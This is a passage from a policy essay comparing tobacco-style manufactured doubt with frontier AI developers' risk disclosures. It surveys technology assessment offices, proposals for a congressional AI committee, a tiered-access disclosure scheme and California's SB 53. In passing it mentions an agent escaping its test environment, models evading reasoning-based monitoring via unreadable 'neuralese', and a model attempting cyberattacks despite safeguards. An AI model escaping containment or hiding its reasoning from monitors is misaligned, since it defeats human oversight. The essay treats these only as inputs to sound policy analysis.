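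Suppose an old treatment helps 50% of patients and a new one helps 55%, but nobody yet knows whether the new one helps 55% or only 45%. Twenty teams each try the new treatment on ten patients. By chance, about 26% of such studies will have fewer than five successes, so we would expect about five of the 20 to wrongly suggest that the new treatment is worse. If patients' results are independent, each success multiplies the odds that the new treatment is better by 55/45, and each failure divides them by the same amount. The table shows what a legislator should conclude if she is initially 25% confident that the new treatment is better and takes the evidence at face value.

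| What she sees | Successes | Her belief that the new treatment is better |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 studies | 110 of 200 | 95% |
| Two typical studies | 11 of 20 | 33% |
| Two typical studies and the five misleading ones | 28 of 70 | 2% |

Every study in the last row is genuine, and the legislator's arithmetic is correct. She is almost certain of something false because someone chose which studies she would see.

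In the full simulations, a single propagandist could often make policymakers nearly certain of the wrong answer while the scientists converged on the right one. Policymakers did better when they listened to more scientists, when the two actions differed more and when each study was larger. In the example, fewer than one in 1,000 studies of 1,000 patients would give a misleading result, so the propagandist would have almost nothing to share. Adding scientists often made policymakers do worse if they still heard from only a few, because it gave the propagandist more misleading results to choose from.

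Weatherall and colleagues also modelled a propagandist who runs tests and publishes only the convenient results. A propagandist who can afford 1,000 trials of action B does best to treat each trial as a separate study. If B works 55% of the time, it will fail in about 450 of these studies, and the propagandist can publish just those. An AI developer is closer to this propagandist's position, because it tests its own models and decides which results to release.

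Well-meaning people can also cause a weaker version of this effect. A journalist who tried to be balanced by reporting one result supporting each side every round slowed policymakers' progress towards the truth and never improved it.

The simulations can't show how much the tobacco campaign delayed regulation, since smoking was also popular and the industry gave politicians a lot of money. They also assume that policymakers don't account for how the propagandist selects studies. A legislator who knew that someone had picked the five studies for her could largely ignore them, which is one reason the cigarette makers hid their funding.

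### What the wrong consists in

Kessler's judgment treats the wrong as deceiving individuals who bought cigarettes or might buy them. That was a wrong, but it isn't the only one. She did not hold the companies liable for six acts that were testimony to Congress, because American law gives special protection to attempts to persuade the government.

Deception also can't explain why people who saw through the campaign have a complaint. A doctor in 1970 might have known that smoking caused cancer and wanted strict limits on cigarette advertising. The companies never fooled her, but she still had to live under laws made by a public they had confused.

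Honest mistakes can also cause harmful delay, which is a problem for the view that manufactured doubt is wrong because of the harm from delay. A senator who sincerely thought the evidence against tobacco was weak, and blocked a bill for ten years, might have caused as many deaths as the tobacco companies without wronging anyone in the way they did. The harm still matters, because the companies' campaign likely contributed to many early deaths, and that made it much worse than a campaign about something trivial.

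The best explanation of the wrong is that manufactured doubt leaves people unable to judge together. Nobody can gather all the evidence about cigarettes or AI alone, so citizens have to assume that the evidence that reaches them is a roughly fair sample of what others have found. Manufactured doubt exploits that assumption, and so does more damage than silence. In the jury model, suppose that each of 101 voters reads the public evidence correctly 60% of the time, and that a campaign reduces the chance that this evidence supports the right answer from 70% to 40%. The majority would then be right only 40% of the time instead of 69%. Adding more voters would not help.

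A failed campaign is a hard case for this explanation. Suppose the firm secretly funds an institute with a neutral name, which sends legislators only the most reassuring studies of AI risk. A journalist exposes the scheme, everyone ignores the studies, and the licensing bill passes. The campaign has deceived nobody, delayed nothing and left the legislature able to judge. If the wrong consists in actually leaving the public unable to judge, the firm has done nothing wrong, which is hard to believe.

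Someone who puts 500 forged ballots into a box and loses the election by 10,000 votes hasn't changed the result, but he has wronged the other voters by secretly trying to take more than his share of a decision that belonged to all of them. The firm has done something similar, so the wrong is its covert attempt to control a collective decision by corrupting the evidence people use to make it, and success makes that wrong worse. This account also fits Christiano's view that citizens should have equal resources for forming their judgments, and it explains the doctor's complaint.

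The comparison with forged ballots has limits, because legislators can examine a bad argument and reject it, whereas officials will count a forged ballot if they don't spot it. Manufactured doubt is therefore much less serious when people can easily check the evidence themselves, but they often can't when the evidence concerns catastrophic AI risk.

### Telling it from sincere dissent

In 1955 an independent doctor might have said that nobody had proved smoking caused cancer. The cigarette makers were saying the same thing, and Kessler accepted that scientists did not reach a consensus until 1964. But the companies' internal documents already recognised the link. We therefore can't identify manufactured doubt just by looking at what someone says, and have to ask about their conduct:

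- Do they believe what they are saying?
- Would they publish results that went against them?
- Do they disclose who is paying?
- Do they acknowledge the evidence on the other side?

The cigarette makers did badly on all four criteria. ExxonMobil did badly on the first, if Supran and colleagues are right, but it allowed its scientists to publish work that contradicted its public position. Sincere people can also fall short, since many researchers never publish their null results and most campaigners lead with their best evidence. The speakers' beliefs matter most and are also the hardest to find out.

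Intent to deceive is even harder to prove in a company, where the scientists may believe one thing and the chief executive another. In *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2009), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit doubted that a court could establish a company's intent by combining what different employees knew, and looked instead at the executives who made or approved the statements. But it let judges infer what those executives knew from circumstantial evidence, such as research that was widely accepted inside the company. Exxon circulated its 1982 projection widely among managers, which is good evidence of what they knew then but weaker evidence of what its chief executive believed in 2000.

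The scientists whose work a campaign uses may also be sincere. The tobacco industry supported Wilhelm Hueper, whose research correctly linked asbestos to lung cancer. The industry valued his findings because they drew attention to another cause of the disease.

Accusations of manufactured doubt can themselves damage public debate, because they let people dismiss a critic without answering the criticism. Those who correctly questioned Robert Kehoe's limit for safe exposure to lead were disputing the leading authority. Disagreement with most experts should therefore never count as evidence of bad faith. Anyone who makes the accusation should have evidence of misconduct and should still answer the critic's argument.

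Courts rightly demand a lot of proof before they punish anyone for misleading the public, which protects honest critics but makes the remedy slow. The tobacco trial involved almost 14,000 exhibits. According to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA Inc., et al*, the companies fought for 16 years against displaying corrective statements in shops. The signs went up in nearly 200,000 shops in October 2023, almost 70 years after the Frank Statement.

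### Do AI developers manufacture doubt?

*Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* (Ezell and Bucknall, 2025) uses the history of the tobacco, drug and chemical industries to classify ways companies can keep others from understanding risks. The tobacco case includes an example of each.

| Type of practice | What a company does | Tobacco example |
|---|---|---|
| Information generation | Influences what research people do, and how | Lawyers directed research projects |
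| Information visibility | Controls who sees the results | Companies suppressed research and destroyed documents |
| Perceived credibility | Affects how far people trust the evidence | Companies presented scientists they funded as independent |
| Acknowledgment | Avoids or limits recognition of a risk | Companies called the link with cancer an open question |

This classification is useful because it covers more than withholding results. A developer that published every result it had could still avoid investigating awkward questions, which is presumably why Ezell and Bucknall include mandatory experiments among the remedies they discuss. But they say only that AI developers may have incentives to conceal or distort evidence of risk, and a pattern from other industries can't show that developers have done so.

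The best direct evidence concerns control of visibility and includes Anthropic's open redactions and OpenAI's late disclosures. There is a little evidence about credibility. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), which compares large technology companies with the tobacco industry, cites a Reuters report that Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in AI research. That instruction is worrying, but much less serious than secretly funding a learned society.

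None of this amounts to manufactured doubt. No public document shows an AI developer planning to make the public unsure of a catastrophic risk that its own leaders believed was real. The charge would also be hard to prove, because researchers have established much less about these risks than they had about smoking by 1964. Someone who doubts that AI will escape human control may simply find the arguments weak.

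But the cigarette makers' plans stayed largely secret until courts obtained the documents, so it isn't very reassuring that no such plan has come to light. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that AI development is so opaque that outsiders find it difficult or impossible to judge whether companies' safety measures reduce the main risks.

### Do they exaggerate the danger?

Many critics make the opposite accusation, that AI companies exaggerate the risks. In 2023 Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, said that some large technology companies were spreading fear of human extinction to avoid competing with open-source AI. In October 2025 the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulation that would suit it. A simpler version of the charge is that warnings of catastrophe are good advertising because they make the product seem very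 powerful.

A developer that deliberately exaggerated the risks would commit the same wrong as the cigarette makers. If it privately put the chance of disaster at 0.1% but told legislators it was 10%, it would be trying to control their decision by corrupting their evidence. It could also do this without lying, by running 20 tests and publishing only the five in which its model behaved most alarmingly.

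The motive is plausible, because strict rules could burden smaller rivals most, but a company can also benefit from a warning that it sincerely believes. Some warnings have also looked excessive in hindsight. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its text generator GPT-2 for fear of misuse, then released it that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. But this shows only that OpenAI was cautious about something that turned out to be fairly harmless.

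The companies' lobbying doesn't fit the accusation very well. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, and in 2025 Altman argued against requiring government approval, which is hard to reconcile with seeking a licensing system that would keep out competitors. Anthropic's record fits better, since it has endorsed several safety laws, but those laws would bind Anthropic too. Some of the people who warn most strongly about extinction, such as Nate Soares, don't work for a developer.

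The best evidence of exaggeration would be private estimates lower than the public ones. The little we know suggests the opposite. The private version of Anthropic's August report was slightly more alarming than the public one, and many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI are reportedly more worried than their companies' releases suggest. One small discrepancy and a news story don't prove much, and employees of an AI company may be unusually inclined to believe that AI is powerful. But critics have not produced comparable evidence of exaggeration.

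Both accusations could be true of one company if it understated the danger when talking to legislators considering a ban and exaggerated it to investors. Outsiders could test both accusations as Supran and colleagues tested ExxonMobil, by comparing the company's public statements with its staff's dated estimates and its full list of test results. Those records would show whether the staff privately thought the risk was far lower than their chief executive claimed.

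## What institutions help legislatures understand a technology?

Suppose the legislature gets everything it could ask for before the licensing vote: the firm's list of tests, its dated estimates and all 300 pages of results. The firm's staff wrote these documents for each other. The documents record how often a model completed a dangerous task, but not how much a licence would reduce the risk. Before members can use them, somebody has to work out that reduction and identify what else is missing.

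If nobody in the legislature can understand the disclosed documents, members will ask the firm's employees, who understand them best. Disclosure would then leave legislators almost as dependent on lobbyists as before. Congress has made this more likely by cutting its staff. R Street's *Rebuilding a Technology Assessment Office in Congress* (2018) cites a count of the cuts since 1985: 50% at House committees, 20% at Senate committees, 29% at the Congressional Research Service (CRS), which answers members' questions, and 41% at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes.

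The usual remedy is technology assessment, meaning an organised study of a technology's likely effects, done for a legislature or the public.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

In the 1960s, American legislators felt outmatched by government scientists rather than by companies. Senator Edward Bartlett complained in 1963 that committees got their expert advice on a programme from the same scientists who had conceived it and would spend the money. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* recounts several such complaints. Congress responded with *The Technology Assessment Act of 1972*, which created a congressional office to identify technologies' good and bad effects early.

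The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) answered to a board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties. OTA's director also sat on the board but could not vote. The chair alternated between the House and the Senate. A council of outside experts advised the board on request.

A study usually began when a committee chair requested one, sometimes on behalf of the minority party's senior member. The board or the director could also start one. Once the board had approved a proposal, a small staff team recruited an advisory panel of outside experts and representatives of interested groups. The panel typically met a few times to criticise the team's plans and drafts, but it did not have to agree with the conclusions. Contractors did much of the research. Other outsiders reviewed the draft before the board authorised its release. The final report set out options for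 Congress without recommending one.

The budget of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) grew from $2 million in 1974 to $21.3 million in 1995. Congress capped OTA's permanent staff at 143 for the agency's last decade. OTA produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other publications.

### The lie detector study

We can trace the effect of OTA's 1983 report on lie detectors fairly well. That year President Reagan signed a directive that would let agencies require employees to take polygraph tests in investigations of leaks, and the Defense Department wanted to use the tests more widely for screening. Jack Brooks, who chaired the House Government Operations Committee, asked OTA whether the tests worked. OTA reviewed the research and found some evidence that polygraphs could help investigate specific crimes, but very little evidence that they worked for screening.

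Screening is harder because few of the people tested are guilty. Suppose an agency tests 10,000 employees, ten of whom are leaking secrets, and the test is right 90% of the time for guilty and innocent people alike. It will flag nine of the ten leakers, but also 999 innocent employees. Fewer than one in 100 of the people flagged will be guilty. A legislator who had heard only that the test was 90% accurate would probably have expected far more of them to be guilty.

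Early in 1984 the administration suspended the polygraph part of its directive. In 1988 Congress barred most private employers from using lie detectors to screen job applicants, after a debate in which supporters of the ban relied on OTA's findings. Trade unions and civil liberties groups had opposed the tests for years, so OTA deserves only part of the credit. But it gave legislators a trustworthy answer to a technical question while they were still deciding. OTA could answer the question because much of the relevant research was public, but it could not have learned about the firm's 2% estimate from published research.

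### Why OTA took no sides

In *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996), the political scientist Bruce Bimber argued that the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was neutral because it served many committees. Experts who work for a president, he argued, come under pressure to support that president's policies. The leaders of OTA's committees often disagreed with each other, and any of them could harm the agency, so taking sides would have made dangerous enemies. On his account, OTA stayed neutral to survive, and its neutrality didn't depend on its analysts being unusually virtuous.

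Bimber's explanation is encouraging for anyone designing a new office, because it is easier to recreate incentives than to find unusually virtuous analysts. But neutrality probably also weakened support for OTA. An office that never recommends anything rarely gives a member a victory to be grateful for, so few of the many people who respected OTA would fight hard for it.

### Slow, duplicative and biased?

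The most common complaint about OTA was probably that it was slow. Participants in a 2018 workshop at Georgetown University said that its reports could take 18 months or more. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House Science Committee, said that too many arrived well after Congress had made its decision. OTA's defenders reply that it also provided briefings, testimony and short memoranda while its studies were under way. Delay is a more serious problem for AI than it was for most of OTA's subjects, because at their recent pace, AI time horizons would grow 32-fold during an 18-month study. An office that studied AI would have to publish short updates and treat the long report as background.

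The charge of duplication is weaker, although it was the main argument for closing the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Ron Packard, who led the House subcommittee on Congress's own spending, said that CRS and GAO could do the same work. *The OTA Legacy*, published by the office itself, says that GAO mainly evaluated existing programmes and CRS gave quick answers, while OTA did deeper technical analysis. Universities and the National Academies, which advise the government on science, also study technology. But Jon Peha of Carnegie Mellon University pointed out that the Academies usually try to agree on what Congress should do, when many members would rather have a reliable account of their options.

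Critics on the right also accused OTA of bias, especially over Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned shield against ballistic missiles. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, praised OTA's independence in 1984 but alleged that some OTA staff had set out to discredit the shield. Experts at the government's missile defence office and at Los Alamos National Laboratory questioned the accuracy of OTA's study of the shield. OTA's director had three analysts review the study, and they told him not to withdraw it. Heritage described all three as unsympathetic to missile defence. Rush Holt, a physicist who served in Congress, later said that OTA had simply concluded that the technology wouldn't work as claimed.

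Staying neutral on a question like this is hard when one party's president has staked so much on the answer. Having equal numbers from each party on OTA's board helped, but Democrats had controlled the House throughout OTA's existence, so Republicans had some reason to see the agency as the majority's office. In a report for the Wilson Center, a research institute, Richard Sclove argued that OTA's appearance of objectivity hid value judgements about what to study and how to frame it. Pamuk makes the same point about experts in general, and a balanced board can't remove the problem.

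In 1995 a new Republican majority wanted to cut Congress's own costs. One of its members, Amo Houghton, proposed keeping about three-quarters of the Office of Technology Assessment's 190 jobs and moving them into the Congressional Research Service. His proposal failed, and the office closed on 29 September.

### Could OTA have obtained the 2% estimate?

OTA's founders were worried about the executive branch, so they required federal agencies to supply whatever information OTA requested. Companies had no such duty, but OTA's board could subpoena witnesses and documents from anyone. A subpoena needed a majority of the board's 13 members. The director couldn't vote, so seven of the 12 legislators had to agree. Each party had six, so at least one member from each had to vote in favor.

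The board could legally have forced the firm to hand over the 2% estimate and the evidence behind it. But OTA seems to have relied on cooperation, and there is no well-known case of the board using a subpoena against a company. A company could also have delayed disclosure for months by fighting a subpoena in court.

A subpoena also can't produce evidence that doesn't exist. If the firm had never tested its model, OTA could not have run the tests itself, because Congress barred it from running laboratories or test facilities. OTA could have hired a university or an independent evaluator such as METR to do it. But the board's subpoena power covered "books, papers, and documents", and a court might well decide that this doesn't include access to a running model.

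The Office of Technology Assessment could publish its findings unless doing so would break security laws or its board invoked an exemption in the Freedom of Information Act, such as the one for trade secrets. The board could therefore have read a firm's evidence in private and published a summary. This would have been a form of tiered access, with members of both political parties checking the evidence withheld from the public.

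Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) but never repealed the law that created it. PolicyRisk's *Title 2, The Congress*, a summary of the current US Code, still lists the subpoena power of OTA's board. Congress would only need to appoint a board and appropriate money to reopen OTA, though it would do well to also give the office a right to test AI models.

### Expert offices and citizens' panels in Europe

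Several European parliaments set up offices of their own while OTA was still open.

| Office | Who runs it | Who chooses the topics | Main products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST), Britain, 1989 | Parliament's own staff | A board of MPs, peers and outside experts | Briefings of a few pages, which outside experts review |
| Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag (TAB), 1990 | A research institute in Karlsruhe, under contract to parliament | The parliament's research committee | Long reports |
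| Danish Board of Technology, 1986 | A public body until 2012, then a private foundation | Its own board | Citizens' panels and expert studies |

POST reduces the problem of slowness by writing briefings short enough for a busy member to read just before a debate. TAB is better placed to answer questions that need months of original analysis. Its staff work for an outside institute but report to a committee that includes every party in parliament, which gives them much the same reason to stay neutral that Bimber found in OTA. POST and TAB have both lasted longer than OTA did.

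Neither POST nor TAB can compel a company to hand over its files. They rely on published research and voluntary interviews, so they can explain the public record but can't make a company's secrets public.

The Danish Board of Technology brought in the informed views of laypeople, which Sclove thought OTA never learned to do. Former OTA staff called this criticism unfair, because outsiders took part in every study. But those outsiders mostly represented organised groups, and a panel that includes both a trade association and a campaign group may still have no layperson who lives with the technology.

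In a consensus conference, the Board's best-known method, about 14 citizens with no special knowledge of a subject spent two weekends preparing. They read an introduction to the subject, decided which questions they wanted answered, and helped choose the experts. The conference lasted three or four days and was open to the public. The experts gave talks and the citizens cross-examined them. The citizens then withdrew to write a report that they could all accept. The next day they read it to the experts and an audience that included politicians and journalists. The experts could correct factual mistakes but not change the conclusions.

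After the first conference, on gene technology in 1987, the Danish parliament left the genetic engineering of animals out of a new research programme. After a 1989 conference on food irradiation, it decided to allow the practice only for dried spices. In both cases the politicians followed the citizens' advice, but some may already have been inclined that way. Simon Joss, who studied the conferences' impact in the 1990s, found that members of parliament generally knew of them and that some had led to parliamentary debates or initiatives. It was much harder to show that the conferences had changed a law. Each conference also relied on a dozen or so volunteers, which is too few to represent a country.

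A conference on the licensing bill would have let citizens choose the questions, and one of them would surely have asked how likely a disaster was. But the firm could have declined to attend, or sent someone to say the risk was low. Like POST and TAB, the Danish Board had no power to make the firm answer. The Board also had little protection from politicians. Although people in other countries had copied its methods for years, the state withdrew its funding, and in 2012 it became a private foundation.

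### What replaced OTA

Congress gradually asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to take over some of the work of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). GAO started with a $500,000 pilot study of biometric technologies for border control, which drew on 35 outside experts and was published in November 2002. It produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, fewer than one a year. In 2019 it created a team called Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics, which had 49 analysts and planned to grow to 140, close to OTA's old staff limit.

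Some people still wanted to restore OTA. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Congress Needs the Office of Technology Assessment* argued that GAO and CRS could hardly take over OTA's work because both had fewer staff than when it existed. In 2019 the House voted to give OTA $6 million, but the final budget left the money out. A study Congress had commissioned recommended strengthening GAO and CRS and adding a congressional science adviser. Harvard's Ash Center's *Science, Technology, and Democracy* (2024) lists another proposed successor, a Technology Assessment Service.

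GAO has a good reputation with both parties, and it can demand records from federal agencies. It usually can't demand them from a private company unless a law or contract gives it access. GAO could therefore do little to uncover the 2% estimate, but it is well placed to examine what the government has learned from AI developers.

### Testers who answer to ministers and presidents

The US executive branch has learned a good deal about frontier AI through a kind of access that no congressional office has ever had. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to ExecutiveGov. Some were of unreleased models, and developers often reduced or removed safeguards so the center could see what the models could do. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with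 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for tests before release.

Very little of the work of CAISI, the US government's AI center, has reached Congress. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments in June 2026. It had already removed the center's new director after four days. By November the center had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but no permanent leader. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports, citing two former officials, that the administration had asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some observers think this could bring the center more money and prominence, while critics fear that officials could alter or tone down its findings.

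Bimber's theory would predict something like this, because the center answers only to the president. Its staff have no opposing party to protect them if the president dislikes a result, though they may be as careful as OTA's were.

Members of Congress have resorted to writing letters. In August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, asked the commerce secretary why the administration had reportedly blocked the center's reports. Such reports can help legislators question the government. In the same letter, Khanna quoted an assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, that the center and its British counterpart had published together in July. They found that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting cyberattacks, and Khanna used that finding to ask what the government planned to do.

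The White House has also kept its rules for testing frontier AI models secret. It finished a voluntary testing framework in August but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still secret in September, and Democrats were still asking for answers in October, according to Gold (2026) in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration. The administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Publishing the details of a test could let a developer prepare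 for it, but that can't justify hiding from Congress who does the testing and what happens when a model fails.

Britain's AI Security Institute has done better than the American center. Its budget is roughly six to eight times as large, depending on whether one counts a temporary loan to the center. Transformer notes that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with several of their 2026 models list multiple vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that the American center found. Members of Parliament can read those documents and question the ministers responsible for the institute.

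But the institute is part of the government, and its chief technology officer is also the prime minister's AI adviser. Parliament mostly learns what the institute, ministers or the companies choose to publish. The institute also lacks regulatory powers. Developers cooperate with it voluntarily, and they might stop if legislators could demand every result. Legislatures can avoid that problem only by making the tests compulsory.

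These institutes can therefore serve legislatures, but only if a law requires them to. In June, a House committee advanced a bill that would establish the American center in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer reports that the bill would raise the center's funding to $20 million and order a study of whether to move it. Congress could also require the center to send its assessments to the White House and the leaders of both parties at the same time. The leaders would then at least know when the administration was withholding something.

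### A Senate committee on AI

Several Democrats want Congress to obtain the information itself. *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*, a press release from Senator Ruben Gallego's office, proposed a committee on AI with subpoena power and bipartisan membership and leadership. It mentions an Anthropic researcher who had resigned with a warning about the industry, and a senior colleague who responded that the chance of AI destroying humanity within a decade was more than 10%. The proposal was therefore partly a response to what two employees had said publicly about the risks. *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026) reports that Senator Ben Ray Luján also called for a bipartisan committee in September.

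The idea gained importance in November, when Democrats won both chambers. Senator Hickenlooper of Colorado (2026) wrote to the two candidates for Senate majority leader and suggested a select committee with the "power and resources" to help the Senate keep up with AI. One of them, Chris Van Hollen, replied with a plan for a bipartisan committee of both chambers and mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies, according to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026). Congress had not created either committee by early December.

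A committee with subpoena power could demand the firm's estimate and the assessments that the White House has kept from Congress, though the White House might fight the demand for its assessments in court. If the majority could issue subpoenas alone, the committee would act faster than OTA's board, which needed votes from both parties. But the minority would find it easier to dismiss the committee's findings as a partisan attack.

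The senators on such a committee would also need people who could interpret what they obtained. A reopened OTA or a larger GAO team could do this at modest cost. At its largest, OTA cost about $35 million a year in 2019 prices, compared with the about $30 million a year that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together now spend on federal lobbying.

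## Which developer knowledge does public deliberation on frontier AI need?

A Senate committee with subpoena power could demand almost anything from an AI developer, including its training code and staff messages. Most of this would be useless to a legislator, and some of it would be dangerous to publish. The committee needs a way to decide what to ask for and how much of it to publish.

Public deliberation arguably needs the developer knowledge that could change which option a reasonable legislator or voter would choose. People who decide without it don't know what is at stake, which is the problem described in premise 2.

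### How the test works

Suppose a licence would halve the chance of a disaster that kills 5,000 people, and a legislator thinks licensing is worth its cost if it saves at least 20 lives on average. If *p* is the chance of disaster without a licence, she should vote for the bill when

0.5 × *p* × 5,000 ≥ 20

which means when *p* is at least 0.8%. If everyone in the debate assumes that the chance is about 0.4%, she votes against the bill, because it would save only ten lives on average. The firm's 2% estimate raises that to 50 lives and changes her vote, so it passes the test. She has no use for a more exact figure, such as 2.1%.

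Other reasonable legislators would put the threshold somewhere else, and knowledge passes the test if it could change any of their votes, so the test is fairly easy to pass. It also has to apply to facts in combination, because five minor incidents might together change a vote that none of them would change alone. Whether knowledge passes depends on the options being considered. Legislators need to know how fast AI is speeding up research when they vote on a bill to limit the pace, but this matters little to a bill on labelling chatbots.

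A fact can be relevant to public deliberation and also help an attacker, so relevance alone does not justify publishing it. But if a fact is not relevant, the argument from self-government gives no reason to disclose it.

### What passes

Public deliberation clearly needs the results of capability tests, because legislators can't sensibly regulate a danger without knowing whether models can cause it. It also needs developers' forecasts, because laws take time to pass. If today's model can't carry out a serious cyberattack alone but its developer expects next year's model to be able to, a legislator who would otherwise wait may decide to act now.

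Incidents are the nearest thing to the failed experiments that Dewey wanted societies to learn from, but they are useful only with some context. A report that an agent escaped its test environment twice is alarming if the developer ran 50 tests and much less so if it ran five million. Legislators also need to know which safeguard failed, since that affects what they should require.

Knowing about internal deployment, a developer's use of its own models inside the company, can change what kind of law people think is worth passing. The licensing bill covers only the release of models. If much of the danger arises while a developer uses a model to write code or run experiments, a licence for release comes too late, and a legislator might prefer to regulate internal use. The public also needs to know about AI's role in building AI, because it bears on whether to adopt the speed limits that Amodei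 has suggested.

Public deliberation needs the level of risk that the firm accepts as well as its estimate of the risk. If legislators knew that the firm would accept a risk of up to 3%, some who thought 2% was tolerable might still want a law to stop the next model from reaching 2.9%.

The reasoning behind a safety claim matters because a firm's 2% figure could come from hundreds of tests or from an informal vote. The reasoning also shows what the claim depends on. If the figure assumes that software will catch a misbehaving model, a legislator might want the licence to require that software.

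Public deliberation needs information about disagreement among staff when their estimates fall on opposite sides of somebody's threshold. If half the safety staff put the chance of disaster at 0.1% and half at 4%, the licence would save an average of 2.5 lives by the first estimate and 100 by the second. The legislator with a threshold of 20 lives would want to know why the staff disagree, but she would not need their names.

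### What mostly fails

Public deliberation does not need a model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model. Even specialists can learn little about how a model will behave by reading them, and a legislator would learn nothing. Tests are far more informative, and an evaluator can run them without a copy of the weights. Someone who stole the weights, however, could remove the model's safeguards. Legislators do need to know how well a developer protects its weights, because they might want to set a minimum standard.

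Public deliberation doesn't usually require developers to disclose trade-secret methods either. A legislator may care that a new training method doubled a model's abilities at the same cost, but she doesn't need to know how it works. Methods that themselves affect safety are an exception. For example, developers monitor their models partly by reading the reasoning the models write in English. A model that reasoned in "neuralese", a form people can't read, would be harder to monitor, and legislators might want to ban neuralese. They would then need to know whether any developer was using it, but not how to build it.

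Public deliberation doesn't need details that would help an attacker, because legislators can understand a danger without the instructions for causing it. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the state's AI transparency bill, describes a classroom exercise at MIT. Within an hour, students used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens and get instructions for making them. The analysis doesn't name the pathogens, and the names probably wouldn't have changed any votes.

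A sceptic could reply that nobody should believe an alarming claim when the proof is secret. That is a good reason for tiered access, which is meant to let a trusted outsider check the proof.

### Who should see what

| Kind of knowledge | Public | Legislators, in addition | Regulators and auditors, in addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability results and forecasts | A list of tests, the main results and the range of forecasts | Closed briefings on the most dangerous abilities | Full results and the right to run new tests |
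| Incidents | What happened, how often and which safeguard failed | A fuller account, including security details where needed | Logs and interviews |
| Internal deployment and AI's role in building AI | How widely the company uses unreleased models, and how much they speed up research | Likely effects of proposed limits | Usage data and access to the models |
| Risk estimates and accepted risk | The estimate, its range, the ceiling and the reasons for it | Answers under oath | Dated drafts and working papers |
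| Reasoning behind safety claims | A summary with the main assumptions | The safety case with few redactions | The whole safety case and its evidence |
| Staff disagreement | An anonymous range of views | Testimony from staff who want to give it | Private interviews |
| Model weights | How well the company protects them | Closed briefings on security | Supervised use of the model, without a copy |
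| Trade-secret methods | Whether the company uses a method that affects safety | The method's effects | Inspection on the company's premises |
| Details that would help attackers | That the danger exists and how serious it is | A closed briefing without instructions | Access for a few cleared specialists |

Most of the developer knowledge that passes the test belongs in the public column in some form, so that column is a company's longest list of commitments. Citizens' equal standing requires this disclosure, and journalists and rival experts can't criticise what they haven't seen. Legislators get more than the public mainly when they need to check a company's account or discuss a security problem.

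A developer shouldn't be the only one to decide what the public needs to know, because it has a stake in the answer. The facts most likely to change a vote are often the ones it would most like to keep secret.

### California's SB 53

California already divides risk knowledge between the public and officials, though in a different way. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, as Faegre Drinker's *California's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act & More Developments* (2025) said it would. Its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

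Each of these developers publishes two main documents. One is a framework that explains how the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, including those from internal use. The other, published with each new model, summarises the developer's risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The developer can redact trade secrets and security details, but it has to say what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the original for five years. This redaction rule is close to the open secrecy rule that could pass Kant's test.

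Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. About every three months, the largest developers must send it a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their own models. California's public records law doesn't cover either report. The office may pass incident reports to the Legislature, but doesn't have to. From January 2027 it must produce an annual report on incidents, without naming companies.

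An earlier version of the bill would have required developers to publish their assessments of internal use. Lawmakers removed that requirement late in the process. In its analysis of the bill, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said this was one of several changes meant to address opponents' concerns. But the committee also said it was particularly important for the state to receive these assessments, because the most serious risks may emerge well before release. The amendment therefore kept from the public the information people are least likely to get elsewhere.

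The firm in the licensing case could comply with SB 53 and still keep its 2% estimate from legislators before the vote. The estimate is about its next model, so the firm wouldn't have to publish a summary until release. If staff were already using the model, the office would get a summary in confidence. The firm might never have to publish its 3% ceiling either. In its framework, it must explain the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, which is different from saying how much risk it will accept.

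The public may never get a report on a model that a developer decides not to release. According to Lau and colleagues, OpenAI announced on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns. SB 53 would not have required the company to disclose those concerns to the public, although they would interest any legislator who wanted to regulate internal use.

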